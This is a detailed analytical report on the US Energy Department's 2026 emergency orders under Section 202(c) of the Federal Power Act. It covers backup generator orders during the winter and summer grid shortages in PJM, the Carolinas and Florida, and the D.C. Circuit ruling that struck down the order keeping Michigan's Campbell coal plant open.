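In its request, Duke described what can go wrong when standby engines run for days. Many diesel engines inject a fluid into the exhaust to reduce nitrogen oxides, and Duke warned that supplies of it could run short. Engines could also use up the running hours in their permits or become overdue for maintenance. Duke wanted permission to keep some of them running between alerts, because an engine that stops may not restart promptly and pollutes more as it starts. Keeping them running would make the supply more dependable but burn more fuel when the grid didn't need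 the help.

On Tuesday 27 January, Duke's customers in the Carolinas used a record 37,308 megawatt-hours in one hour, as Turner reported in *Duke Energy experiences record-breaking demand during winter storms* (2026). That was about 2 percent below the combined forecast for the two utilities of about 38,100 MW. Duke later said that its own power plants and storage could not have met the demand alone, and that it had bought electricity from neighboring utilities at high prices.

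Neither Duke nor the Department has reported that any customer's generator ran under the order. Duke still had the order extended to noon on 3 February because forecasters expected snow and a second cold spell at least as severe as the first.

### Florida

The cold then moved south. Duke Energy Florida (2026) expected temperatures 20 to 25 degrees Fahrenheit below the seasonal average, in a state where many homes use electric heating. Over the weekend of 31 January, Wright issued seven emergency orders to five Florida utilities. Three of the orders covered backup generators, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Florida’s Grid During Prolonged Cold Snap* (2026).

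All three Florida orders went to public bodies. The Orlando Utilities Commission and Lakeland Electric are city utilities, and the Florida Municipal Power Agency (FMPA) supplies power to town utilities across the state. With the three earlier orders, that makes six for backup power, although the Department's fact sheet gives the total as five.

| Recipient | In force | Backup power listed by the applicant | Reported use |
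|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | 24–27 January | No list | None |
| PJM | 26 January–2 February | No list | None |
| Duke Energy, Carolinas | 26 January–3 February | No list | None |
| FMPA | 31 January–3 February | 54 MW | No separate figure |
| Lakeland Electric | 31 January–6 February | 16 MW | No separate figure |
| Orlando | 31 January–6 February | About 56 MW, plus two entries with no figure | More than 400 hours of running time |

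The Florida utilities, unlike the others, knew which generators their requests covered. Orlando's list was a short email that one of the utility's vice presidents sent on Saturday evening. It began "This is what I have on file", and a colleague forwarded it to the Department 12 minutes later. Half of the listed capacity, 28 MW, was at Terminal C of Orlando's airport (Woody and Gillingham, *DOE 202 Request*, 2026). Publix, a supermarket chain, had another 12 MW, and the rest was at water and wastewater plants.

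FMPA's *Customer Back-up/Emergency Generation* (2026) covers 18 towns and utilities and includes generators at water works, city halls, police buildings, a school and more Publix stores. Lakeland offered only city-owned equipment. Lakeland Electric's *Generating Units and City-Owned Backup Generation Resources* has 42 entries, more than half of them for small stations that pump sewage toward a treatment plant. The smallest generator is rated at 30 kilowatts, about a hundredth of the capacity of each 3 MW engine in the hypothetical Virginia data center.

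The Texas and PJM orders exempted many of these kinds of sites, such as water plants, but in Florida such sites were a main source of relief. The two approaches do not conflict much, because the Florida cities were offering their own equipment and could judge how much diesel to hold back. Orlando Utilities Commission's *Request for Emergency Order Under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act* (2026) described the generators as available and asked only that they be allowed to exceed their permit limits.

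Orlando warned that the permits could matter after the cold spell, because an engine that ran too long could fall into a regulatory category with stricter controls. It therefore asked the Department not to count the emergency hours toward the engines' running time.

More than 100 local entities supplied about 300 MW of backup power on 2 February, according to the Department's fact sheet. That is about 0.6 percent of the roughly 48,600 MW winter peak expected for peninsular Florida. It may have mattered more to a small utility that was short of power. The fact sheet doesn't give the alert level, the reserves or the hours involved, so there is no way to tell whether the generators prevented a blackout.

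The 300 MW is also hard to reconcile with the applications, whose three lists add up to only about 126 MW. Orlando left two entries blank, for the airport's other terminals and for "other retail and distribution centers", which could account for part of the difference.

According to the fact sheet, a Florida utility confirmed that hundreds of Publix stores had used their generators. That utility was probably much larger than any of these three, since Orlando's 12 MW covered all the Publix sites on its list and only nine of FMPA's 18 entries mention the chain. If so, the stores may have been running their generators under an ordinary demand response program, and the Department may have credited its orders with power that didn't depend on the orders.

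The fact sheet also calls the backup orders "the largest demand response program in American history". PJM alone had about 7.8 GW of contracted demand response in the summer of 2026, 26 times the backup power that ran in Florida. The description could be true only if it includes all the generators that operators might have called on but didn't.

Running time is public only for Orlando's backup generators. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-26*, a June order about a coal unit in the city, gives their reported running time under the backup order as more than 400 hours. This must be a total for all the generators, since the backup order lasted less than 150 hours. The Department gave no figure for the electricity they produced. If the average engine ran at 2 MW, which is a high estimate for this list, 400 hours would come to 800 megawatt-hours. The coal unit produced 66,230 megawatt-hours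 in the same week.

No data center is named in any of the three lists or in the fact sheet, and Orlando's blank entry for other retail and distribution centers is unlikely to include one. According to the public record, the first backup power used under these orders came from water works, supermarkets and perhaps an airport, and their owners seem to have been willing. These cases give little indication of how a large data center would respond to an order to leave the grid at short notice. Even so, the Department cited the Florida episode in May when it announced a new order covering PJM's data centers (American Public Power Association, 2026).

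## May to September 2026: the heatwave orders and the near use of backup power on 2 July

The Department of Energy issued its first backup order for PJM since the winter on 18 May, during a spring heatwave. By early September, it had issued three more rounds of orders for PJM and one for the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across 14 states in the middle of the country. The table gives demand and outages in gigawatts.

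| Orders | In force | Forecast peak | Actual peak | Out of service | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM, May | 18–20 May | 136.0 | 136.2 | No figure | EEA 1, local demand response |
| PJM, early July | 30 June–7 July | 162.9 | 162.7 (168.2 without demand response) | 18.4 | EEA 2, backup warnings on two evenings |
| PJM, mid-July | 14–21 July | 162.7 | 159.0 | 17.7 | EEA 1 |
| Southwest Power Pool | 26 July–3 August | No figure | No figure | No figure | Unclear |
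| PJM, September | 1–8 September | 152 | 152.8 | 15.5 | Demand response |

PJM didn't direct any data center to leave the grid in these months. It came closest on the evening of 2 July.

### The May shortage

PJM recalled generators from maintenance on 14 May and gave their owners until just after midnight on 18 May to finish the work, according to PJM's *May 2026 Operations Summary* (2026). Any plant still out after that would count as having broken down, which hurts its owner's reliability record. Even with the recall, PJM expected to have less than 5,800 MW of reserves at the peak on 18 May, so it applied for a backup order on 17 May.

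PJM's demand forecast for 19 May was close. It expected 135,961 MW (PA Environment Digest, 2026), and demand reached 136,222 MW. This was the second-highest May peak in over a decade, according to *Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026).

The harder problem was getting power into the zones around Baltimore, Washington and Northern Virginia. Six weeks before the July heatwave, PJM called on about 710 MW of demand response there and another 110 MW around Columbus, Ohio, where some lines were out of service and the remaining ones were congested. In his review, Dajewski told PJM's members that the order moving data centers off the grid and onto backup power "would have been necessary" if a large plant or an important line serving the three eastern zones had failed.

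### Preparing for July

On 25 June, PJM again recalled equipment from maintenance, effective 29 June. It then applied for two orders. Bryson asked for authority over backup generation on 27 June, and for permission to run power plants past their permit limits on 29 June. In both letters, Bryson gave a forecast peak of about 162,860 MW for Thursday 2 July and warned that the figure could rise.

PJM's backup request was more specific than the orders that followed. In it, PJM defined a large load as a site with a peak demand of at least 50 MW and asked that utilities be allowed to disconnect large loads from the grid. The 3 July extension contains neither provision. PJM left the disconnection request out of its mid-July and September applications.

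Wright signed both orders on 30 June.

### The evening of 2 July

Temperatures passed 100°F in Baltimore, Washington and Philadelphia. *June Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026) reports that PJM's average temperature, weighted by local electricity use, reached a record 97°F.

The times below come from PJM's log for July and from Baker (2026), in *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3*.

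| Time | Event | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 11:30 a.m. | First demand response call, to customers who get two hours' notice | All of PJM |
| 3:45 p.m. | Call to customers who get 30 minutes' notice | Eastern zones |
| 4:45 p.m. | The same call | Western zones |
| 5:00 p.m. | EEA 2 and emergency demand response | All of PJM |
| 5:18 p.m. | Plants ordered into their emergency output range | Mid-Atlantic and Dominion |
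| 5:32 p.m. | Warning that large loads may have to switch to backup power | Mid-Atlantic and Dominion |
| 5:36 p.m. | Deploy All Resources Action | Baltimore, Pepco and Dominion |
| 5:55 p.m. | Metered demand peaks at 162,713 MW | All of PJM |
| 8:20 p.m. | Backup warning ends | Mid-Atlantic and Dominion |
| 9:30 p.m. | Last demand response customers released | All of PJM |

PJM had planned for a hot afternoon, but the shortage worsened quickly after 4:45 p.m. because some generators tripped offline as demand neared its peak. At the peak, 18,363 MW was out of service, about 3,500 MW more than at the previous day's peak. The Straits Times' *Eastern US power grid operator orders emergency curbs*, a Reuters report, described a sharp and sudden drop in generation that forced PJM to call on expensive standby plants.

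*The Record We Won't Know for Sixty Days* (kilovar1959, 2026) reports that the price of electricity reached $1,139 per MWh at 5:01 p.m., when PJM's shortage pricing was already active.

The 5:00 p.m. call for emergency demand response was a call for backup generation. Baker defines emergency demand response as customers' own generators whose permits don't let them run until PJM declares EEA 2. Their owners had enrolled and were paid to be available. So some backup generators probably ran that evening, although PJM never used its federal authority to order others to start.

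PJM issued the backup warning under its procedure for overloaded lines, not the one for a general shortage of capacity. There was such a shortage too, but the lines into the Washington area limited how much power PJM could send there. PJM noted that it had no generation or switching available to relieve an overload on many of the at-risk lines and transformers in Dominion's zone, including the Morrisville to Loudoun line. If another piece of equipment had failed, PJM would have had to reduce demand nearby. Loudoun County has the world's largest concentration of data centers, so moving them to backup power would have been an unusually direct way to reduce that demand.

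After the Deploy All Resources Action at 5:36 p.m., the next major step in PJM's manual was to direct data centers to switch to backup power.

### How close PJM came

PJM asked the Department for an extension the next day. In *Request for Extension of Existing Emergency Order No. 202-26-33*, Bresler (2026) wrote that PJM had been "close to having to trigger" the backup procedure the previous evening "if certain system contingencies were to have arisen", meaning failures of plants, lines or other equipment.

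The Department of Energy granted the extension the same day. It cited this letter to support a stronger claim, that conditions had "nearly compelled" PJM to direct the generators. According to PJM, it would have needed the data centers only if something else had failed, a condition the department's wording leaves out.

PJM tries to run the grid so that it can lose any one large plant or line without cutting off customers. On 2 July it could apparently do this only by counting on data centers to leave the grid within 15 minutes, which none of them had done before on PJM's orders.

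### What averted the step

Demand response probably helped the most. PJM estimates that without it, demand would have averaged 168,158 MW between 5 and 6 p.m., breaking the 2006 record of 165,563 MW. The metered peak, which is the most power PJM actually supplied, was about 5.4 GW lower. Most of the difference must be customers' cuts, although the estimate is an hourly average and the metered peak is a reading at a single moment. The estimate was preliminary, because PJM needs about 60 days to collect meter data and calculate how much customers cut.

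By a rough calculation, PJM would have been about 4 GW short without those demand response cuts. It had about 182.4 GW of capacity, and subtracting 18.4 GW of outages and the actual demand of 162.7 GW leaves 1.3 GW. The calculation ignores trade with other grids and treats wind and solar crudely, so the true margin could differ by several gigawatts. It was still probably much thinner than on 14 October, for which the same calculation, using PJM's demand forecast, gives about 8.5 GW.

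Emergency customers entitled to two hours' notice didn't have to respond until 7:00 p.m., over an hour after demand peaked. Their help was still useful, because solar output fell as the sun went down. Plants other than wind and solar had to supply about 149 GW at the moment of peak demand and 153.5 GW later, even though total demand had fallen.

Coal and gas plants provided most of the extra power. EPRINC's *First Summer 2026 Heat Wave* (2026), a short analysis by an energy research foundation, found that coal output rose from 14.3 GW the week before to 24.2 GW, and gas output from 43.6 to 55 GW. Its flat 7.5 GW figure for wind and solar understates their contribution on 2 July, when they were supplying almost 14 GW at peak demand.

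PJM gained more from cutting exports than from imports. About 700 MW was arriving from New York, close to the scheduled amount, according to S&P Global. Over the heatwave, PJM cut about 22,500 MWh of non-firm exports and 4,000 MWh of firm exports, which it normally tries to protect. It also had to cut about 12,200 MWh of imports under a procedure for relieving overloaded lines. PJM was a net importer only for part of 3 and 4 July, according to *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors* (Hanson, 2026), a review by the regional reliability organization.

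Finally, nothing else important failed. PJM could influence the other factors but not this one, and after 5:36 p.m. it had little left to make up for the loss of another big plant.

On Friday 3 July, PJM called on emergency demand response at 2:00 p.m., three hours earlier than the day before. It still issued another backup warning at 5:22 p.m., for Dominion's zone alone, and kept it in place until 7:50 p.m. Thunderstorms and lower demand followed over the holiday weekend.

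### Why May was tight at a much lower demand

PJM was one failure away from using backup power in both the May and 2 July shortages, even though peak demand in May was 32 GW lower than the 2 July peak would have been without demand response.

The difference was due to maintenance. PJM hasn't published its total outages for the May emergency, but if demand on 18 May was expected to be near 136 GW, reserves of less than 5.8 GW imply that roughly 40 GW was unavailable, more than twice as much as in July. The American Public Power Association reported that the Department attributed the May order partly to seasonal maintenance of plants and lines.

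In July, nearly every generator that could run was already running, so PJM had to rely mainly on reducing demand and exports. In May, much of the missing capacity was under repair. As in October, PJM could have had more of that capacity only by postponing repairs that had to be done eventually.

The transmission problem was similar in both months. During the three days in May, PJM issued 43 warnings that the failure of a particular line or transformer might force local cuts in demand. It issued 68 in the seven days around 2 July. The daily rate was higher in May, when demand was lower but owners had taken lines out of service for maintenance.

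May resembled October more than July, but in May PJM asked only for backup authority. In October it also asked to run plants past their permit limits. A likely reason for the difference is that few plants have used up their annual allowances by May.

### From separate orders to combined ones

The first July heatwave led to four legal documents: an order for power plants, an order for backup generation, and an extension of each. PJM requested the extensions on different days, and they expired a day apart.

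PJM's next application, on 13 July, requested both powers in one letter, and the Department granted them in a single order the next day. *July Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026) lists the combined order among the successes of that heatwave. It also lists the problem of telling plant owners when the order applied to them. PJM had to send a separate message identifying the days it needed their plants.

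The combined order gave PJM two powers with very different thresholds. PJM could direct backup generators only at EEA 3, or as a last resort before that level. In its 13 July application to the Department, PJM said it would dispatch the listed plants as needed for reliability, or whenever any part of its region was at EEA 1, the lowest alert level. It also asked for the first time that emergency emissions not count toward plants' rolling limits.

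The second heatwave was milder than PJM expected. PJM forecast a peak of 162,700 MW for 15 July, but demand peaked at 159,021 MW. Smoke from wildfires in Minnesota and Canada settled over the region from 15 to 17 July, keeping temperatures 2 to 7 degrees below the forecast and reducing solar output. PJM stayed at EEA 1 and didn't call on demand response, and Hanson reports that it was able to send a steady 6 GW to MISO.

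The Southwest Power Pool received a similar combined order on 26 July. Extreme heat had pushed its demand toward record levels while plant outages, weak wind and limits on imports reduced its reserves, according to T&D World's *DOE Issues Emergency Order to Bolster Southwest Power Pool Reliability* (2026). The order didn't require any backup generator to run immediately.

PJM asked for its next combined order on 1 September, the day demand reached 152,800 MW. The Department of Energy lists the order as taking effect that day, but PJM's review gives 2 September. If PJM's date is right, the order began after the week's highest peak, which PJM handled that evening with demand response. A second hot spell, from 15 to 18 September, brought lower demand but far more outages, which reached 37,916 MW on 18 September.

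### Counting the orders

PJM reportedly counted the October order as its ninth of the year for backup power, but a count that includes extensions gives eight. The Department issued six such orders for PJM, in January, May, June, mid-July, September and October, and extended the January and June orders.

The ninth may belong to the second hot spell in September. PJM's review seems to describe emergency orders as in use during both September spells, but the 1 September order had expired a week before the second spell started.

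Other counts differ because they include different things:

- Kilovar1959 called the June order the third time in 2026 that PJM had asked for and received backup authority. This is correct if extensions don't count.
- Ainger, Malik and Wertz (2026), in *U.S. extreme heat breaks power demand record on largest grid*, described the early July orders as the Department's second intervention of the summer. That works only if the May heatwave counts as summer.
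- EPRINC called the power plant order the Department's third under Section 202(c) in 2026. That can't be right for the country as a whole, because the order's number was 202-26-32.

In the "202-26-50" of the October order's title, 202 refers to the section of the law, 26 to the year, and 50 is a running number for the whole country. The 50 doesn't mean that PJM had 50 emergencies, or that the Department had ordered data centers onto backup power 50 times. At least 12 of the 50 orders covered backup generation, counting the six winter orders and the one for the Southwest Power Pool, but not extensions.

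Many of the rest concern individual power plants. Wright first ordered two units at the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania to stay open in May 2025, a day before they were due to retire. He has renewed the order repeatedly since, including for 25 May to 22 August 2026, according to a release reposted by Awesome Capital (2026). A plant kept open this way needs a new order about every 90 days, so a single dispute can add several numbered orders in a year. Short extensions don't raise the total, because they get a letter after the existing number, as in 202-26-33A.

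The Department now uses the section much more often than it did in 2025. T&D World's *DOE Issues Emergency Order to Support Mid-Atlantic Power Grid Reliability* (2025) reported that a July 2025 order for the Wagner plant was the fifth Wright had issued in his first six months in office. By 12 October 2026, the Department had reached order number 50 for the year, or about one every six days.

### Has the emergency power become routine?

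The authority to use backup power was in force in PJM on at least 37 of the first 289 days of 2026, or about one day in eight. PJM issued backup warnings on two of those days but never directed any backup generators to run.

There is some evidence that PJM now asks for backup orders more readily than it needs to. In June 2025, demand reached about 161,300 MW, and PJM managed with demand response and no backup order. In September 2026, it asked for an order when forecast demand was 9 GW below that level. Outages that week were also smaller than in July, although PJM was exporting heavily to neighbors that were even hotter.

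The Department's findings have also become formulaic. Both the May order and the 3 July extension describe "an abrupt, unexpected increase in demand for electric energy relative to prior forecasts". That description fits the second period poorly, because PJM expected demand to fall to 148,725 MW on Saturday 4 July and to 140,153 MW on Sunday. The extension cited Saturday's forecast as justification but misquoted it as about 140,000 MW, almost 9 GW too low. Even the record demand on 2 July was within the range PJM had prepared for, which included an unlikely but plausible summer peak of 169,100 MW.

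The best defense of the early requests is that PJM can't wait until an emergency to apply. The Department took three days to grant the backup order in June, while on 2 July only 36 minutes passed between the declaration of EEA 2 and the last step before backup power. If PJM had applied at 5:00 p.m. that day, it would very likely have had to consider blackouts before it received an answer. An unused order also requires little of data centers beyond some preparation.

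That defense is weaker for the power plant waivers, because PJM uses them. In mid-July, 23 generating units ran past their permit limits for a total of 692 hours, or about 30 hours each. Their combined capacity was 5.47 GW, nearly as much as PJM was exporting to MISO. PJM didn't have to call on any demand response customers during that heatwave, though MISO may have badly needed the power and PJM's own alert was still in effect.

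Repeated orders may simply reflect repeated shortages. PJM called on demand response six times in the summer of 2025, according to its summer outlook, and on nine days in 2026 through mid-October. But the Department's regulations require each shortage to be unexpected, which is harder to argue if PJM can expect one in most hot spells. The backup orders include a similar caution, quoting NERC's standard that an energy alert is "an Emergency procedure, not a daily operating practice".

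## The Michigan coal plant ruling and the legal limits of emergency orders

On 11 September 2026, a month before the October order, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Energy Department had exceeded its power under Section 202(c) when it kept a Michigan coal plant from closing. The judges had to decide what counts as an emergency, and PJM's orders depend on that too. However, the case didn't involve data centers, and the disputed order lasted much longer than PJM's.

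### The orders that keep old plants open

In an executive order of 8 April 2025, President Trump told the department to speed up emergency orders for grid operators that expect to cut off some customers to prevent a complete grid failure. He also told it to find ways to keep plants that it considered critical from closing. PJM's October request resembles the situation Trump described for grid operators, while the Michigan order was an attempt to keep a plant open.

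By September 2026 the department had ordered seven plants to stay open past their planned retirement dates. It began in May 2025 with the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan and the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania, which burns gas and oil. In December it added two coal plants in Indiana and one each in Washington state and Colorado, followed by a coal unit in Orlando in June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, the grid operators don't appear to have asked for any of these orders.

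### Michigan's case

The utility Consumers Energy planned to close its 1,560 MW Campbell plant on 31 May 2025. Judge Cornelia Pillard writes in the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) that the company spent several years preparing for the closure. Michigan's utility regulator and MISO, the regional grid operator, both approved the plan after finding that new sources would more than replace the plant's output. The state's review took a year and drew dozens of participants, according to *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority To Prevent Coal Plant* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Benesch.

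Eight days before the closing date, Wright ordered MISO and Consumers Energy to keep the plant available for another 90 days. Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and nine environmental and public interest groups asked the department to reconsider, which the Federal Power Act requires before opponents of an order can go to court. The department did not answer by its deadline, which counts as a refusal, and the opponents sued in July 2025.

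They argued that the section is for sudden and imminent emergencies and doesn't let the department take over long-term planning. *DOE Orders On Availability Of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged In Court*, an article by the law firm Jones Day on Mondaq, reports that they also cited grid operators' data suggesting the affected regions had enough capacity until at least May 2027. In a separate filing about a later Campbell order, the Public Interest Organizations argued that an emergency must be imminent and unexpected.

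The department replied that the statute defines an emergency broadly and lets the secretary decide when one exists. It dismissed its opponents' proposed restrictions as "nonexistent limitations". At the May 2026 hearing, Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan asked whether the department should issue these orders only when everything else had failed, as S&P Global reported. Robert Stander, arguing for the government, said the secretary didn't have to wait for a blackout. Benjamin Chagnon, a lawyer for the public interest groups, accepted that the grid had problems and said the dispute was over who had the authority to deal with them.

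The three judges ruled unanimously against the department.

### What the court meant by an emergency

The court defined an emergency as "a grid-reliability risk that calls for an immediate response by DOE in particular". Under this definition, the risk must require immediate action, and DOE must have reason to believe that the state responsible for the power supply hasn't acted and won't act in time.

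The need for action "by DOE in particular" comes from the way Congress divided authority over electricity. The states decide which power plants their utilities build and close, and the emergency power is the department's only direct authority over generation, as the National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* explains. Section 202 provides for three levels of federal involvement:

- Under Section 202(a), FERC promotes voluntary cooperation between utilities in a region.
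- Under Section 202(b), FERC can make one power company connect to another and sell or exchange electricity with it, but only if a state regulator or power company asks, and only after an opportunity for a hearing.
- Under Section 202(c), the Energy Department can act without a request or a hearing.

The court read the emergency power in Section 202(c) as a last resort, which the department could not use for a problem that ordinary planning or a request to FERC could solve. It reasoned that if the department could use the power whenever supplies looked tight, the conditions in Section 202(b) would mean very little.

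The court did not require an emergency to be unexpected. It gave the example of a deteriorating nuclear plant that will probably suffer a serious outage in three years unless someone acts now. The plant's condition could be an emergency today if the state can't or won't deal with it.

The Campbell order failed the test on both grounds the department gave. The first was possible shortages in the summer of 2025. But the NERC assessment the department relied on had found adequate resources for MISO's expected peak, and the department acknowledged that MISO had bought enough capacity for the summer. The court held that the mere possibility of a shortage was not enough without details of how severe or likely it was, or when and where it would happen.

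The department later added that most regions would face unacceptable risks within five years. In a July 2025 study, it had projected 817 hours of power shortage a year by 2030 if owners closed 104 GW of plants as announced, and 270 hours if they closed none. The department said these figures showed growth that the grid couldn't support, not blackouts that operators would allow. The court thought a five-year problem was even further from an emergency, because states and grid operators have time to plan for it.

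The court also worried that a plant kept open under a federal order can hold down the price of capacity, which gives companies less reason to build its replacement. It wrote that the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions", as quoted in *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (Howland, 2026).

Until 2024, the court might have had to accept the department's reading of an unclear statute if that reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice that year in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so the judges could decide for themselves what "emergency" means. The secretary may still have more freedom in choosing what to order once an emergency exists, because the statute lets the department require whatever generation or delivery "in its judgment" will best meet the emergency.

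### After the ruling

The court vacated the order, canceling its legal effect. It didn't send the case back to the department, because a better explanation couldn't have given the department a power it lacked. The ruling didn't close the plant, because the order had expired more than a year earlier and lawsuits over the extensions were still pending.

Consumers Energy kept complying with the order then in force, as Common Dreams' *Federal Appellate Court Kills Trump Bid to Keep 'Old, Expensive, and Dirty'* reported. On 13 November, the department issued its seventh order for Campbell. *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026) reported that the owner had by then spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open. How much of this customers will have to pay isn't settled. In October, FERC rejected a plan to recover similar costs for the Centralia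 plant in Washington state.

On 26 October the department asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling, either before the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling wrongly made the emergency power subordinate to the states, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*. West Virginia and 12 other states supported the request. Michigan and the environmental groups answered that the department had misread the decision (Mehta, 2026, *Michigan Urges DC Circ. To Reject DOE Coal Plan Rehearing*).

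On 4 December, the court refused to rehear the case, according to *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order* (Goldberg, 2026). The department can still ask the Supreme Court to hear it. Benesch gave the deadline as 10 December, 90 days after the ruling, but after a timely request for rehearing, the 90 days run from the date the court refuses it. The department should therefore have until early March 2027.

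The lawsuits over the other plants had been on hold until the Michigan decision. One concerns Eddystone, a plant on PJM's grid. The challengers in that case also accuse the department of using its emergency power for long-term planning that belongs to the states (Briseño, 2026, *DOE Accused Of Stretching Emergency Power For Pa. Plant*).

Eddystone may be a harder case for the challengers. PJM had approved the plant's retirement without finding that it threatened reliability, but supported the department's order after Wright issued it. PJM also ran very short of power in 2026, so the department has better evidence for its recent renewals than it had for Campbell. Pennsylvania generally leaves decisions about which plants stay open to their owners and PJM's market. A court would therefore have to decide what it means for a state to have "not acted" when the state doesn't normally make the decision.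 The Michigan ruling doesn't settle this, because Michigan had approved a detailed plan to replace Campbell.

### The October order under the court's test

The October order has little in common with the one the court vacated.

| | Campbell, May 2025 | PJM, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | Nobody; the department acted on its own initiative | PJM |
| Length | 90 days, then repeatedly renewed | Four days |
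| Expected shortage | Possible shortfalls during the summer | Tight supply on 13 and 14 October |
| Size | No specific figure | 900 MW above the reserve requirement on 14 October |
| Place | The Midwest | PJM's region, especially around Baltimore, Washington and Northern Virginia |
| Effect on state decisions | Kept open a plant whose closure the state had approved | Temporarily overrode limits in plants' permits |

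PJM's request matters as evidence because PJM runs the grid and gave the department a forecast for particular days and places, details the court found missing in the Campbell case. The request alone wouldn't make the order lawful, since the statute lets the department act without one and a request can't create an emergency.

Likelihood is harder to judge, because PJM was forecasting tight supply, not a blackout. But the ruling doesn't require the department to wait until a blackout is imminent, and a court would probably accept that a large grid operating close to its reserve requirement needs help arranged in advance.

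The situation also probably called for federal action. No state could have supplied the missing power in two days, and the shortage extended across a grid shared by 13 states and Washington, D.C. But the court wants the department to find that the responsible states haven't acted and won't act in time. Neither the department's release nor the press accounts of the October order mention such a finding. A challenger could argue that the department had to make one, especially since the order came a month after the ruling.

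The permission to run plants past their permit limits may be easier to challenge than the authority over backup generators. PJM could use the backup generators only as a last resort, which fits the court's language well, but it called on the listed plants at EEA 1, when it still had emergency demand response and other steps left. Owners could also have asked state regulators for temporary variances, though getting them for dozens of plants over a weekend would have been difficult. The court's test concerns the states' responsibility for the power supply, so it isn't clear whether their power to relax pollution rules matters at all, and no court has considered the question.

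### Is a shortage caused partly by maintenance an emergency?

Owners had planned most of October's outages, and PJM knew about them when it sent its first advisory on 8 October. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, that doesn't rule out an emergency. By 11 October, the question was what anyone could still do about Tuesday and Wednesday. PJM had recalled the generators, but they could take days to return.

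The department's 1981 rule is a bigger obstacle because it defines an emergency as an unexpected shortage. A federal agency generally has to follow its own rules until it changes them, so a challenger could rely on this definition even though the court didn't read the statute as requiring an emergency to be unexpected.

The department's best answer is the weather forecast. PJM's demand forecast for Tuesday rose by more than 8 GW in four days, several times the 900 MW margin it expected on Wednesday. About 15 GW of plants had also broken down, though PJM has to expect some breakdowns every day. Scheduled maintenance left the grid with little spare capacity, but PJM had not planned for a week this warm.

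An emergency order for 19 October would have been much harder to defend, because maintenance and construction were the only reasons PJM gave for tight supply that day. PJM would have been asking the department to make up for a schedule that PJM and the plant owners had arranged.

This will matter more if similar shortages occur every autumn. PJM could approve less maintenance in the same week, and the states and FERC could press it to do so or to secure more capacity. A court might accept one October order as a response to a warm week but reject a fifth as a substitute for planning. The 1981 rule's restriction on repeated orders supports that distinction. Still, a blackout would hurt customers whether or not PJM had scheduled the maintenance badly, so a judge would probably be reluctant to deny help on the day.

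### Does the section cover customers' own generators?

Even in a real emergency, the department can order only what the statute allows. Its case for including backup generators depends on the word "generation" in Section 202(c). A diesel engine behind a data center generates electricity, and the section doesn't limit the department's authority to generators that belong to utilities or feed the grid. Section 202(b), by contrast, deals with power companies, so the department can argue that Congress deliberately left such a limit out of Section 202(c).

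The department can also use part of the Michigan ruling. The court treated Section 202(c) as an exception to the rule that leaves generation to the states. If an emergency order can cover a state-regulated coal plant, it can arguably cover a smaller generator for the same reason.

The department has also read the section broadly in another case. In May 2025 it ordered Puerto Rico's utility to clear vegetation around certain power lines, which is not generation or transmission in the ordinary sense. The Congressional Research Service found no other order of this kind since 2000. But an earlier order that no court has reviewed doesn't establish that such orders are lawful.

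The main objection is based on state authority. A data center is a retail customer that buys electricity under arrangements that states largely regulate, and its backup engines usually supply only its own building. The Federal Power Act leaves retail sales, local distribution, and most control over generation to the states. The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026) argues that the plant retention orders make the department the "sole final arbiter" of electricity generation. That criticism concerns power plants, but it could apply more strongly to equipment on a customer's property.

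The department's reading also has no clear limit. If "generation" covers any engine that makes electricity, the section would seem to cover a supermarket's generator or one in a homeowner's garage. The orders for PJM apply only to data centers and other large sites because the department chose that limit. A court that rejected the department's "sweeping conception" of an emergency might want a limit from the statute.

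PJM wants the customer to stop drawing grid power, and an order to do that also doesn't fit easily under the statute's terms "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission". The Congressional Research Service notes that the department hasn't used the section even to make a power plant reduce its output, at least in the orders on its website.

The department could reply that the switch is how this kind of generation helps. It might also rely on "delivery", since an order can direct electricity to where it is most needed, and so away from a site that can supply itself. The delivery argument seems weaker if the order is addressed to the data center than if it tells a utility where to send power, and PJM has dropped its request for utilities to be allowed to disconnect data centers.

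Based on the wording alone, the department has a good argument that it can order the engines to run and a less certain one that it can order the building off the grid. The objection based on state authority is strongest when a state has time to make its own rules for data centers, and weaker during a sudden shortage across several states, when the D.C. Circuit would allow federal action.

No court appears to have ruled on any of the backup orders. The closest Supreme Court decision, from 2016, let FERC regulate what wholesale markets pay customers who volunteer to reduce demand, but the backup orders are compulsory. Legal scholars have so far focused on the coal plants. In *The President and the Power Grid*, Klass and Owen (2026) object that the administration has used a power meant for war and sudden emergencies to prevent retirements, and has weakened FERC's role by doing so. A four-day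 order for two days of expected tight supply is much closer to what they describe as the power's original use, but that doesn't answer the question about customers' generators.

### Who could bring a case, and what Congress might change

A data center would have the clearest reason to sue if PJM made it switch to backup power, but PJM has never done so. Without such a switch, a data center could at most complain about the cost of preparing for one. People living near power plants that exceeded their pollution limits might have a better claim against the part of an order that allowed this.

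Opponents of an emergency order have 30 days to ask the department to reconsider, so the time for contesting the October order ran out in November. A short order would expire long before a court could hear the case, but the Campbell case showed that this need not prevent a ruling. A challenger could also sue in another federal circuit, where the judges could disagree with the D.C. Circuit.

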